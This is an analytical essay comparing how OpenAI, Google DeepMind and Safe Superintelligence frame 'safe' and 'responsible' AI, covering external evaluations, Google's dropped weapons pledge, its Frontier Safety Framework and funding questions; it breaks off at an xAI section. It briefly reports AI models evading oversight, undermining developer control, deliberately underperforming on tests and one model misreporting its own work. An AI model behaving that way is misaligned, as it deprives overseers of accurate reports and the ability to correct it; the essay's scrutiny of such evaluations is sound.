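The first agreements came on November 16, when OpenAI named four organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' control and whether safeguards would catch them. METR, which evaluates what AI systems can do, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will check whether OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception and manipulation. Goodfire will study the internal workings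 of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's role resembles contract work, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

Transluce's access is narrower than Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff will have six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' unedited reasoning. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs.

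Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to OpenAI employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She argued that talking to employees matters because they point out what an assessor has missed. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment and that it expected to deepen the arrangements over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance.

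The limits on publication are more serious for the public. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models most relevant to an incident like the Hugging Face breach.

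A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's findings in full, so the pilot could give the board a much better check on management while giving outsiders only a partial one. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and pointed out that OpenAI had invited them voluntarily. But he noted that OpenAI linked the program to its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from September, and left out Altman's stronger pledge.

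OpenAI did agree that Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and that Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI granted or refused and what difference that made. A lab with much to hide would want to avoid such a term, because each refusal will hurt OpenAI's public reputation somewhat, even when the information stays secret. Transluce begins work in early December and intends to do a fuller assessment in early 2027, on terms the two sides have yet to settle.

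## Google DeepMind: what "responsible" AI promises

Google DeepMind, the London-based lab behind Google's Gemini models, usually describes its work as "responsible" AI. On its *Responsibility & Safety* page, the lab states its aim as "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". Like OpenAI, Google has changed its promises over the years, but it still uses the word "responsible".

Calling an AI system "safe" means that it is unlikely to cause serious harm, whereas "responsible" describes how its developer behaved. A careless developer can release a harmless model by luck, and a responsible developer can release a risky one if it looked hard for dangers, took sensible precautions and had good reason to think the benefits justified the remaining risk.

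Nobody knows how to guarantee that a frontier model is safe, but a company can keep a promise to behave responsibly. Outsiders can also check some of its conduct without understanding the model, such as whether it published its test results before a launch. However, a broken promise of responsibility is harder to prove than a broken promise of safety, because a company whose model causes a disaster can still reply that it followed a sound process. It therefore matters who judges the process. At Google DeepMind, the judges include an internal Responsibility and Safety Council, which two of the lab's executives chair.

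### The uses Google once ruled out

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. According to press reports, the founders made an ethics board a condition of the sale. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder and the current chief executive, later said the terms also ruled out military and intelligence uses of DeepMind's technology. These conditions probably mattered most to researchers who had doubts about working for an advertising company. Those researchers had little way to check the conditions, because Google never disclosed who sat on the board. DeepMind also spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, but The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the talks had ended without one.

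Google made its own public promises in 2018, after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew its Maven contract, and in June its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a set of AI Principles. Most were goals, such as building and testing AI for safety, but Pichai also listed applications that Google would not pursue. Data Center Dynamics quoted the ban on weapons and anything else whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly help someone to do so.

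The list was open to interpretation. One could argue that the principal purpose of software that picks out vehicles in drone footage is analysis, and Pichai said Google would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity. Still, the principles seem to have cost Google potential revenue. In October 2018 it stopped bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit the principles. It also said it lacked some of the required certifications, so it probably gave up much less than $10 billion.

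By 2023 Google also had to reassure investors, because ChatGPT had made the company look slow. In February its parent, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion of market value in a day after Google's chatbot Bard made a factual error in an advertisement. At Google's developer conference that May, executives promised to be "bold and responsible", a slogan that suited both investors who thought Google too timid and people who feared it would now rush. James Manyika, a senior vice president, acknowledged a natural tension between the two aims, but the slogan gives no guidance on which should take priority.

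On February 4, 2025, Google removed the list of applications it would not pursue. *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) confirmed the deletion from screenshots of the old page. Jersey Evening Post (2025) quotes the replacement, a section on "responsible development and deployment".

| Subject | 2018 principles | 2025 principles |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Google will not pursue them | No specific pledge |
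| Surveillance | Google will not pursue uses that violate internationally accepted norms | No specific pledge |
| International law and human rights | Google will not pursue technologies whose purpose contravenes them | Google will use "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to align with them |
| Other risky uses | Google will go ahead only if the benefits substantially outweigh the risks | Google will go ahead if the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks |

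The last row hardly changed. Google already weighed benefits against risks in 2018, but it ruled out some uses regardless of their benefits. Since the revision, it can assess a weapons project the same way as any other risky product.

Hassabis and Manyika gave their reasons in a blog post. They wrote that AI had "evolved rapidly" since 2018, that countries were competing for leadership in it and that "democracies should lead". They argued that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together. Fortune (2025) pointed out that the revision came weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration, and that the post did not mention the old pledges.

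The argument about democracies has some force. If the most careful companies refuse all military work, armed forces will buy from the others. But this is a much better reason to drop the pledge on weapons than the one on surveillance. Google had only ruled out surveillance that violated international norms, and it is hard to see why a democracy would need a company to supply that.

The new text is also harder to check. A journalist can discover a weapons contract, but an outsider can't easily tell whether Google's oversight of it was "appropriate". In a public letter to Google, US senator Edward Markey complained that a promise to pursue AI "responsibly" was vague. Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon was over uses similar to those Google had stopped ruling out a year earlier, so it gives some idea of the consequences Google might have faced if it had kept its old pledges.

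### How the Frontier Safety Framework works

Google DeepMind (2025) published version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework on the same day Google dropped the list. So Google was saying less about which uses it would refuse and more about how it would manage catastrophic risks. The current version, 3.1, dates from April 2026.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is built around "Critical Capability Levels", the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if Google took no precautions. Some levels cover misuse for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The others cover AI research. A model reaches the highest of these when it can fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost.

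Suppose a new Gemini model might help someone make a biological weapon. Before its first release outside Google, staff test how much it could help and compare the result with the critical level. They also set an "alert threshold" slightly lower, so that a model doesn't reach the critical level unnoticed between assessments. If the model has reached the critical level, Google adds safeguards, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests and monitoring accounts, and then tries to break them. Staff estimate the remaining risk and write a safety case arguing that it is acceptable. Google can release the model only after "the appropriate governance function" agrees.

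Version 3.1 added lower thresholds, called "Tracked Capability Levels", for harm that would be significant but not severe. One concerns losing control of a model. A model reaches it when it has enough situational awareness and ability to evade basic oversight that Google "cannot rule out" that it would significantly undermine human control. Google then has to reassess the risk periodically, including from sensitive uses inside the company.

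The crucial word in the framework is "acceptable". Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis" and says that safeguards should be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation". When it judges the risk of misuse, it may consider what rival models can already do, because its own model adds less risk if a rival has released an equally capable one with weaker safeguards.

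To take an example with invented numbers, suppose Google will accept a model that adds at most 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a severe attack. Its new model would add 0.5 points if no other model could help attackers, so Google holds it back. Then a rival releases an equally capable model with poor safeguards, which adds 2 points. Most attackers would now use the rival's model, so Google's would add only 0.1 points. Google can now release its model, even though the model is unchanged and the world is more dangerous.

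Releasing the model in this case can be responsible, because holding it back would now prevent very little harm, but the release does not make anyone safer. OpenAI has a similar clause, but it must publicly acknowledge using it and stay more protective than the other lab. Google's framework has neither condition, though it treats the comparison with other labs as only one of several factors. Its list of factors leaves out rivals for models that could speed up AI research or escape control.

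In a review for GovAI's newsletter, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a GovAI team member called the new version a meaningful improvement, praising the earlier thresholds and stronger protection against theft by insiders. But the reviewer found the governance section thin. It is one paragraph long, and in it Google doesn't explain who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. Google also says it will involve outside experts "as needed", without specifying when. These are serious gaps for a lab that promises a good process, because who can say no is a basic fact about any process.

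### Harm without a culprit

Google DeepMind set out a wider view of the dangers in April 2025, in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). The paper covers four areas of risk:

- **Misuse:** a person deliberately uses AI to do harm.
- **Misalignment:** an AI knowingly does something harmful that its developer did not intend.
- **Mistakes:** an AI causes harm without realizing it.
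- **Structural risks:** harm comes from the way many people, organizations and AI systems interact, and no single one of them is at fault.

The paper concentrates on technical defences against misuse and misalignment. To prevent misuse, the lab plans to discover dangerous capabilities early and keep them away from people who would abuse them. To address misalignment, it would first try to train a model that pursues the right goals, partly by using AI to help people judge the model's work. It would then monitor the model and restrict its access as if the training had failed, which can limit the damage from a model that fooled its trainers.

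Structural risks are the most awkward for a company that calls itself responsible. If several labs race to build stronger models, each may follow a reasonable process and still be unwilling to slow down alone. A catastrophe could then happen even though every lab acted responsibly by its own standards. Google DeepMind partly acknowledges this problem in its framework, which says that some of its safeguards would effectively protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". Google DeepMind (2025) presented the April paper as a starting point for conversations with the wider industry, which is sensible but doesn't commit anyone to anything.

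### The Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. It promised to assess a frontier model's risks before deploying it, to report on them publicly, and to explain how outsiders such as governments were involved. But on March 25, 2025, it made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public without publishing any safety results.

Google published a model card, a document describing a model and its tests, 22 days later. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, gave its length as six pages. TIME gave it as eight and found only a brief section on safety. In a 17-page update on April 28, Google reported that the model had made "significant" but not yet dangerous progress in areas including hacking, and mentioned outside testers without naming them. Google had given earlier Gemini models to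 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, but Fortune (2025) could not get Google to say whether it had shared this one.

Google defended the release as "experimental". Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product team, said Google had already run safety tests and would publish a model card when the model went into full production. TIME reported that Google had already rolled the model out to all of its hundreds of millions of free users, which makes this defence less convincing than it would be for a trial with a few hundred testers.

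On August 29, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter to Hassabis from the campaign group PauseAI UK (2025). They called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They wanted Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name its outside testers and say when they tested. Google answered that it was keeping its commitments and that its models underwent "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI", the security institute. Google then told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after the release.

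Whether Google broke its word depends on the promise. PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* says only that Google violated the "spirit" of its promise to assess risks before deployment. Google says it tested the model internally first, and it had agreed to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". PauseAI has a stronger case on the promise to explain the role of governments, because reporters asked Google in April and it did not answer until August. As PauseAI quotes it, that promise has no deadline, so Google can say it was late but not in breach, though a company that wants people to trust its process shouldn't need that defence.

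Google's tests suggest that Gemini 2.5 Pro was not dangerous, and there is no sign that it was. Even so, its release may not have been responsible, because the public could not tell whether Google had finished its checks before the launch.

Models used only inside a company may be more dangerous than publicly released ones, which is a good reason to want safety reports before the public release date and does not excuse a late one. The lawmakers' letter is poor evidence that Google was worse than its rivals. OpenAI had taken 22 days to publish a safety report on its Deep Research tool that February, and PauseAI UK's director told TIME that the group focused on Google because DeepMind was close by.

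Google was much more careful with Gemini 4 Argon in 2026. On September 30 it announced that it would withhold the model from the public for now and release it only to vetted cybersecurity experts, with early access for the US government, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), dated October, runs to more than 90 pages, with separate sections on independent outside testing for all three kinds of misuse and on whether the model recognizes tests and deliberately does badly on them. The title of the accompanying post, Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), uses both "responsibly" and "safely."

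This is a large improvement on publishing six or eight pages three weeks late, but it is weaker evidence that Google is more careful than other labs. Anthropic had already restricted a model in much the same way. In June, the US government had briefly forced Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, and it had then set up a voluntary process for vetting powerful models. By September, a lab that cared only about staying out of trouble would have had good reason to do what Google did.

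### AlphaFold and the cost of going slowly

A lab that withholds a cure may be acting irresponsibly, even if releasing nothing is safe. Google DeepMind's best evidence that it shares the benefits of its research is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. Finding a single shape in the laboratory can take months or years. DeepMind consulted more than 30 outside experts about the risks and benefits before releasing AlphaFold's code in 2021, and by the following year it had helped publish more than 200 million predicted structures in a free database. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work.

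Hassabis uses science to argue for both caution and speed. He has warned that AI could help terrorists design a pathogen, and in 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But he has said that AI might help cure all disease, perhaps within a decade. If he is even partly right, people will die because of a delay, and a responsible developer has to count those lives along with the ones it puts at risk.

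That is a serious argument, but AlphaFold supports only part of it. AlphaFold predicts the structure of molecules and cannot write malware or evade its overseers, so its benefits came without most of the dangers the Frontier Safety Framework is meant to control. Its success shows that AI can do a great deal for science, but does not show whether science needs general systems like Gemini at the pace Google is building them. Hassabis would presumably reply that general systems will speed up far more of science than any single-purpose tool. That may be true, but AlphaFold is not evidence for it.

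The release of the next version, AlphaFold 3, also showed how hard it can be for outsiders to tell responsibility from commercial interest. Google DeepMind described the system in the journal *Nature* in May 2024 without releasing the code, and outside researchers could use it only through a website that limited what they could do. Many scientists protested that they could not check the results. Google released the code for academic use that November. A more powerful biological tool might justify more caution, but Alphabet also owns Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company that stood to gain from keeping the system away from competitors.

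### Who the message is for

In its report on responsible AI, Google (2025) names some of its audiences when it lists researchers, industry experts, governments and users as groups it must work with. It also counts its contributions, including more than 300 research papers on responsibility and safety. These figures are evidence of effort, but they give little information about how risky the models are.

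The strongest case is for governments as an audience. The argument that democracies should lead is aimed at them, Google made its Seoul commitments at a summit two governments hosted, and the US government got early access to Argon. Governments can also respond by regulating Google or buying from it. The word "responsible" suits officials because they are used to judging companies by their procedures.

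Google DeepMind tells scientists, some of whom are possible recruits, about AlphaFold and free databases, and gives business customers a more practical message. A Google Cloud marketing page reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google AI executive, compared developing AI to designing airplanes or bridges. The same page describes how the drug company Bayer is using AI to develop medicines faster. Companies buying software want to know that their supplier has procedures in case something goes wrong, and the word "responsible" suggests that it does. But the comparison is generous to AI, because engineers can calculate what load a bridge will bear and nobody can yet do the same for a frontier model.

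The evidence that Google is also speaking to Alphabet's shareholders is indirect. Alphabet has warned investors since 2019 that AI could raise ethical problems that hurt its brand, so investors have a reason to want reassurance, but they also want Google to make sales. On the day Google removed the pledges on weapons and surveillance, Alphabet told investors it planned to spend about $75 billion on capital projects in 2025, much of it on AI. The timing may be a coincidence, because the blog post also introduced Google's yearly report on responsible AI. But the word "responsible" suits investors, since it lets Google take almost any contract it can show it reviewed properly.

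Google's employees have probably lost influence. Their protests led to the 2018 principles, and in May 2024 nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts. Nine months later, Google dropped its pledge on weapons.

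## Safe Superintelligence Inc.: the company name as a promise

Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) put its promise in the company's name, where it is harder to take back than Google's pledge on weapons, which Google removed by editing a web page. Ilya Sutskever, who had co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, founded SSI in June 2024 with Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, whom Hetzner (2024) described as a former AI executive at Apple. SSI has not released a model, a product or a paper. Outsiders can judge it by little more than its name, a founding statement of about 220 words and Sutskever's occasional interviews.

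### What the founders promised

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) wrote in its founding statement, "SSI is our mission, our name, and our entire product roadmap." The company said it would have "one goal and one product" and a business model that protected safety, security and progress from short-term commercial pressure. Sutskever told Bloomberg, in remarks quoted by GZERO Media, that SSI would "not do anything else" until it had built a safe superintelligence.

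Anyone can check whether a company is selling something, and so far SSI has kept that part of its promise. The safety part is much vaguer. SSI plans to advance capabilities "as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead". Taken literally, this would require SSI to stop making its AI more capable whenever its safety research fell behind. But the founders did not explain how to measure whether safety is ahead, or who would decide. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind at least list the dangerous capabilities that trigger extra safeguards.

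Sutskever made the rule harder to interpret that September. In The Star's interview *Ilya Sutskever on how AI will change and his new startup Safe Superintelligence* (2024), he compared SSI's goal to a mountain and said the most important safety work would happen at the top, once the nature of AI had changed. That sounds like capabilities first and safety second. He may only have meant that nobody can finish making a new kind of AI safe before it exists. That is reasonable, but it is also close to OpenAI's argument that good safety research needs powerful models.

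The founders didn't explain the business model either. According to Capital Brief, SSI is an ordinary for-profit company, without the nonprofit parent that OpenAI has or the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever in November 2025 how SSI would make money, Sutskever replied that it was focusing on research and that the answer would "reveal itself". So SSI's protection from commercial pressure comes from not yet having a business, and it lasts only as long as investors keep funding the company.

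### Safe like a nuclear reactor

The word "safe" could refer to any of the five things that labs call safety, but Sutskever was unusually clear about which one he meant. He told Bloomberg that SSI meant "safe like nuclear safety as opposed to safe as in 'trust and safety'", the usual name for the teams that moderate content at internet companies. In this sense, the engineers' job is to prevent a disaster, and a chatbot that swears is only a minor problem. He had already likened alignment to the problem of getting energy from a reactor without an accident in *Ilya Sutskever’s thoughts on AI safety (July 2023)*.

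The comparison also sets a high standard. Nuclear engineers understand the physics of a reactor, and in most countries they must convince an independent regulator that it is safe before they switch it on. They have also learned a great deal from operating reactors, including from accidents. SSI has no such regulator, and Sutskever told Patel that nobody yet knows how to build the kind of AI he has in mind.

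Success is also less clearly defined for superintelligence than for a reactor, which is safe if it doesn't release dangerous radiation. Sutskever suggested to Patel that companies should build an AI that cares about sentient life, which he thought might be easier than building one that cares only about humans, because the AI would be sentient itself. Patel objected that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs, so such a system might not give humans much weight. Sutskever conceded that this might not be the best criterion and added that capping the power of the strongest systems would help, though he wasn't sure how to do it. He was candid about a hard question, but his answers mean that SSI's founder has not settled what "safe" in the company's name requires.

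### The argument for having no products

SSI calls its plan a "straight shot", meaning that it would build superintelligence without selling weaker systems along the way. The founders never set out the argument step by step, but it seems to need four claims:

1. Commercial pressure makes labs less careful.
2. A lab with no products escapes that pressure.
3. Investors will pay for such a lab until it succeeds.
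4. The lab can learn how to make its AI safe without releasing it to the public.

There is decent evidence that commercial pressure makes labs less careful. Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team with Sutskever, left OpenAI over safety concerns (Fortune, 2025) and complained that it had put products first. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without safety results while trying to catch up with rivals. Customers can also make a lab more careful. They would soon have noticed, for example, that GPT-6.1 Astra misreported its own work. But they can't tell whether a model would escape control, so a lab that worries mainly about disasters loses little useful discipline by having no customers.

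Selling nothing may not free a lab from the pressure. TIME quoted Sutskever as wanting to avoid getting "stuck in a competitive rat race", but a lab that sells no chatbots can still race to build superintelligence, and SSI plans to go "as fast as possible". TIME counted SSI as at least the third AI company, after OpenAI and Anthropic, whose founders believed they could build superintelligence more safely than their competitors, and observed that the race had sped up with each new entrant.

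SSI also needs a lot of computing power. Sutskever argued to Patel that the $3 billion SSI had raised by then went further than it seemed, because rivals spend much of their money on running models for customers and on engineers and sales staff for their products. Patel replied that, by public estimates, OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever thinks SSI can prove its ideas without matching that. Even so, he has had to keep raising money, so SSI faces pressure from investors instead of customers.

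### How long will investors wait?

Investors have readily funded SSI so far. It raised its first $1 billion three months after it was founded, all in cash rather than cloud computing credits, according to Axios' *Ilya Sutskever's AI startup raises more than $1 billion* (2024). The forecasting company FutureSearch lists three funding rounds in *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026).

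| Date | Amount raised | Valuation of SSI |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $1 billion | $5 billion |
| April 2025 | $2 billion | $32 billion |
| July 2026 | About $5 billion, from Nvidia | Not disclosed |

Nvidia and SSI did not publish the size of the last investment. 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注* (2026) attributes the $5 billion figure to press reports, including in Bloomberg and the Financial Times. The total raised is also uncertain. The three rounds add up to about $8 billion, but the same article cites data from PitchBook, a market research firm, that put the total at $7 billion before Nvidia's money arrived. Sutskever's figure of $3 billion in November 2025 supports the $8 billion total, unless SSI quietly raised more before Nvidia invested.

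These rounds show that investors will put money into SSI, but the argument also depends on their willingness to wait. Gross told Reuters in 2024 that SSI wanted backers who would accept "a couple of years" of research before a product reached the market. In November 2025, Sutskever told Patel that AI able to learn as well as a person, and then surpass people, was 5 to 20 years away.

The difference matters a great deal to an investor. Suppose someone bought shares at the $32 billion valuation and wants a return of 25% a year. If SSI issues no more shares, it has to be worth about $98 billion if it succeeds after 5 years, or about $2.8 trillion if it succeeds after 20. Those figures assume that success is certain. If the chance of success is only one in ten and the shares are otherwise worthless, SSI has to be worth nearly $1 trillion after 5 years or about $28 trillion after 20. Anthropic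 and OpenAI have reached valuations of around $1 trillion, so an investor could reasonably bet on the 5-year outcome. Betting on the 20-year outcome would take extraordinary patience, or a belief that superintelligence will be worth more than any company in history.

The Israeli business newspaper Globes reported in August 2026 (*SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*) that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. Globes gave no source, so this is weak evidence, but the report appeared almost exactly when Gross's "couple of years" ended.

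Nvidia's investment is not good evidence of patience either. Nvidia makes the chips that SSI needs, and Globes expected SSI to repay the investment by buying them. Nvidia can therefore profit from SSI long before superintelligence exists. Reuters' *Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* reported in April 2025 that both Nvidia and Alphabet, Google's parent, had invested. Alphabet also has more than one interest in SSI, since it builds competing models.

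Sutskever himself has given better evidence that he will wait. Meta tried to buy SSI in 2025, while SSI was raising money at the $32 billion valuation, and he refused. Gross, then chief executive, left for Meta that June, and Sutskever took over the job. In a notice to staff and investors, Safe Superintelligence (2025) said it was flattered by the interest from buyers but wanted to see its work through. Sutskever later told Patel that Gross had "in some sense said yes" to Meta and so gained access to money sooner. A founder who cared only about quick money would have taken Meta's large, certain payment. But a founder who expected the shares to rise would also have refused, whatever he thought about safety.

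### Learning safety in private

The claim Sutskever has come to doubt most is that SSI can learn what it needs in private. When Patel asked him in November 2025 whether the plan was still a straight shot, he answered "Maybe". He still saw merit in staying out of the market, but said the plan might change because superintelligence could take a long time and because there is "a lot of value" in the best AI being out in the world, where people can see it.

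He argued that seeing a powerful AI work persuades people much more than reading an essay about one. If people can't imagine what is coming, they won't prepare for it, and he thinks most AI researchers can't imagine it either. He said that over the past year he had come to give more weight to releasing AI "incrementally and in advance". He expects governments and the public to demand action, and companies to become much more cautious, once AI feels powerful to them.

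This leaves out the other half of OpenAI's case for gradual release, which is that developers learn from use. Patel put that argument to Sutskever, saying that aircraft and Linux became more reliable because people used them, found failures and fixed them. Sutskever replied that even a straight shot would end in a gradual release, and that the only question was what a lab should release first. That makes his disagreement with OpenAI smaller than the slogan suggests. But if the first release is superintelligent, the early mistakes could be much more serious than those of a weak chatbot.

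Sutskever's picture of superintelligence makes this problem worse. He described it to Patel as something like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little at first and learns each job by doing it, so deployment would involve a period of trial and error. Unlike a nuclear reactor, such a system would keep learning new skills after it was inspected, so SSI could test it thoroughly before release and still not know how it would behave after a year of work as a programmer or a doctor.

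SSI has a good reply to part of the objection. Other labs are already releasing AI, so the public can get used to it without SSI's help, and SSI can study those labs' accidents without releasing anything itself. But those lessons are most useful if SSI's system resembles theirs, and Sutskever says his company differs from other labs mainly in its technical approach.

Another problem with the straight shot is that one safe superintelligence doesn't protect anyone from an unsafe one that another lab builds. Sutskever expects several companies to reach this point at roughly the same time, and he thinks things could go well if the first several systems all care about sentient life. For that to happen, rivals would have to adopt good methods too, and they can't copy what SSI keeps secret. He predicts that companies will come to agree on how to align such systems as the danger becomes more obvious.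 They might, but it would be because rivals became frightened, and SSI's isolation would have contributed little.

### What a name commits a company to

People notice a new company name much more readily than a new clause in a policy, though changing a name takes only some paperwork and "Safe" in a name does not legally guarantee that the company's AI will be safe. If SSI started selling an ordinary coding assistant, its name would remind readers of the original plan in every article about the launch. A name also can't include exceptions, whereas OpenAI and Google can relax some of their safeguards if a rival behaves badly.

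SSI's name gives the company an extra reason to avoid small and medium-sized scandals, though Sutskever has said these are not the kind of safety he means. If SSI released a chatbot that gave a teenager terrible advice, the name would make the bad press worse than it would be for a company called something else. The name adds little reason to avoid losing control of a superintelligence, because the embarrassment of having called it safe would hardly matter next to the other consequences.

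The name also commits SSI to building superintelligence. After years of research, a careful lab might conclude that nobody knows how to build it safely and nobody should try yet. SSI would find that conclusion hard to accept, because superintelligence is its only planned product and investors have put billions of dollars into it. A name like "AI Safety Research Inc." would have left that option open, but the company would probably have raised less money.

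OpenAI's name shows how a company's practice can move away from what people thought its name promised. Many people took "Open" to mean that the company would share its research and code. But in 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through a service it controlled, and in 2023 it would not reveal the size of GPT-4. Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that sharing so much in the early years had been a mistake. When Elon Musk, another co-founder, sued OpenAI in 2024, it responded by publishing an email Sutskever had sent him in January 2016, weeks after the company's launch, arguing that "Open" meant everyone should benefit from AI and that it was fine not to share the science. The next day Musk offered to drop the case if OpenAI renamed itself "ClosedAI".

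OpenAI had a case for withholding model weights, because publishing the weights of a dangerous model is irreversible. But its founders had privately understood their promise differently from the public, and one of them, Sutskever, later put "Safe" in the name of his next company. SSI could repeat the problem by releasing a polite assistant and calling it safe in the sense of content moderation, without having achieved what Sutskever meant by nuclear safety.

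OpenAI suffered little for disappointing people who expected its name to mean openness. It put up with years of jokes, kept the name and gained hundreds of millions of users. It released two open-weight models in 2025 but kept its strongest ones closed, which anyone could check by trying to download them. If a company can survive such a visible mismatch between its name and its conduct, SSI has even less to fear from one that outsiders can't see.

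### Testing a lab that publishes nothing

Even labs that release models are hard to check. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute could not properly test whether the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked. But the institute had a model to examine. Outsiders can try to break a released model's safeguards, compare its behaviour with its safety report, and complain when the report is late, as British lawmakers did with Google. They cannot do any of this with SSI, which has no released model and no safety report due.

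NVIDIA (2026) announced in July that it had invested in SSI after getting "rare access" to its closely guarded research, and that Nvidia's next generation of chips would increase SSI's computing power about tenfold. Sutskever said SSI had "research that is worthy of scaling up". Nvidia's decision to invest is some evidence that the research is promising, but hardly any that it is safe, because Nvidia was deciding whether to invest and sell chips, and it reported no findings about safety. The announcement still called SSI a "straight-shot" lab with one product, eight months after Sutskever's "Maybe".

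SSI has a respectable reason for secrecy, since publishing a breakthrough could speed up the race. Sutskever told Patel that when one lab releases a new kind of AI, its rivals learn that something different is possible and try to work out how to do it. But this doesn't explain why SSI has published nothing about how it tests for danger, who can stop an experiment or how it protects its work from theft. It could also invite outside evaluators under a confidentiality agreement, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done, but it has announced no such arrangement. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether SSI is a careful lab guarding a dangerous discovery or a careless one with nothing to show.

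Without information, people have traded rumours. In August 2026 Gavin Baker, whose fund has invested in SSI, said the company would launch its first model within days, and Globes reported speculation that the model could keep learning by changing its own weights as it read. On November 14, FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026) found that SSI had still released nothing, and put the chance of any public model, product or research before the end of the year at 5%.

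### Researchers and investors

SSI's founding statement is aimed mainly at potential recruits. It ends with a job advertisement that offers the world's best engineers and researchers the chance to do their "life's work" without distraction from "management overhead or product cycles". SSI also says it chose Palo Alto and Tel Aviv for the talent available there. A researcher who left a big lab because products came first would recognize the complaint and, at least after joining, could check the promise more easily than the public can. By August 2026 SSI had only about 50 employees, so it doesn't need to persuade many people.

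The founders also wrote that their investors were "aligned" with the goal. Gross told Reuters that SSI wanted to be "surrounded by investors who understand, respect and support our mission" (Business Day, 2024). Sequoia Capital is one of those investors, and its *Safe Superintelligence* describes the company almost entirely in the words of the founding statement. The company's name serves partly to warn investors not to expect quarterly sales figures.

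It is hard to tell how much the word "Safe" helped attract investors or staff. Reuters' *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI in talks to be valued at $20 billion* attributed investors' interest to Sutskever's track record as well as to SSI's unusual approach, and he could probably have raised a great deal of money under another name. Sutskever says that Gross was the only person to leave SSI for Meta, which suggests that the staff believe in something, perhaps the mission, the research or the value of their shares.

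The founding statement contains almost nothing for consumers or governments, since SSI had no product to sell and little to regulate. If SSI follows Sutskever's newer view and releases AI early so that the public and officials can see what is coming, it will have to start talking to them, and they will want to know what "Safe" means.

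## xAI: truth-seeking against "woke" and cautious AI

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015, founded xAI in 2023. The company put its chatbot, Grok, on a social network with hundreds of millions of users and advertised that it would answer questions other chatbots refuse. Musk accuses other labs of making their AI "woke", by which he means biased towards left-wing views on subjects such as race and gender.

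Musk makes two separate claims for xAI. The first is that many restrictions on chatbots reflect political bias, so a good chatbot should have fewer of them. The second is that an AI built to be as curious and truth-seeking as possible would be safe, because it would want to keep humans around. Someone could think ChatGPT is too cautious about politics and still think a curious superintelligence would be very dangerous. Musk uses the word "truth" for both claims, so people can easily take evidence for one as support for the other.

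### From TruthGPT to Grok

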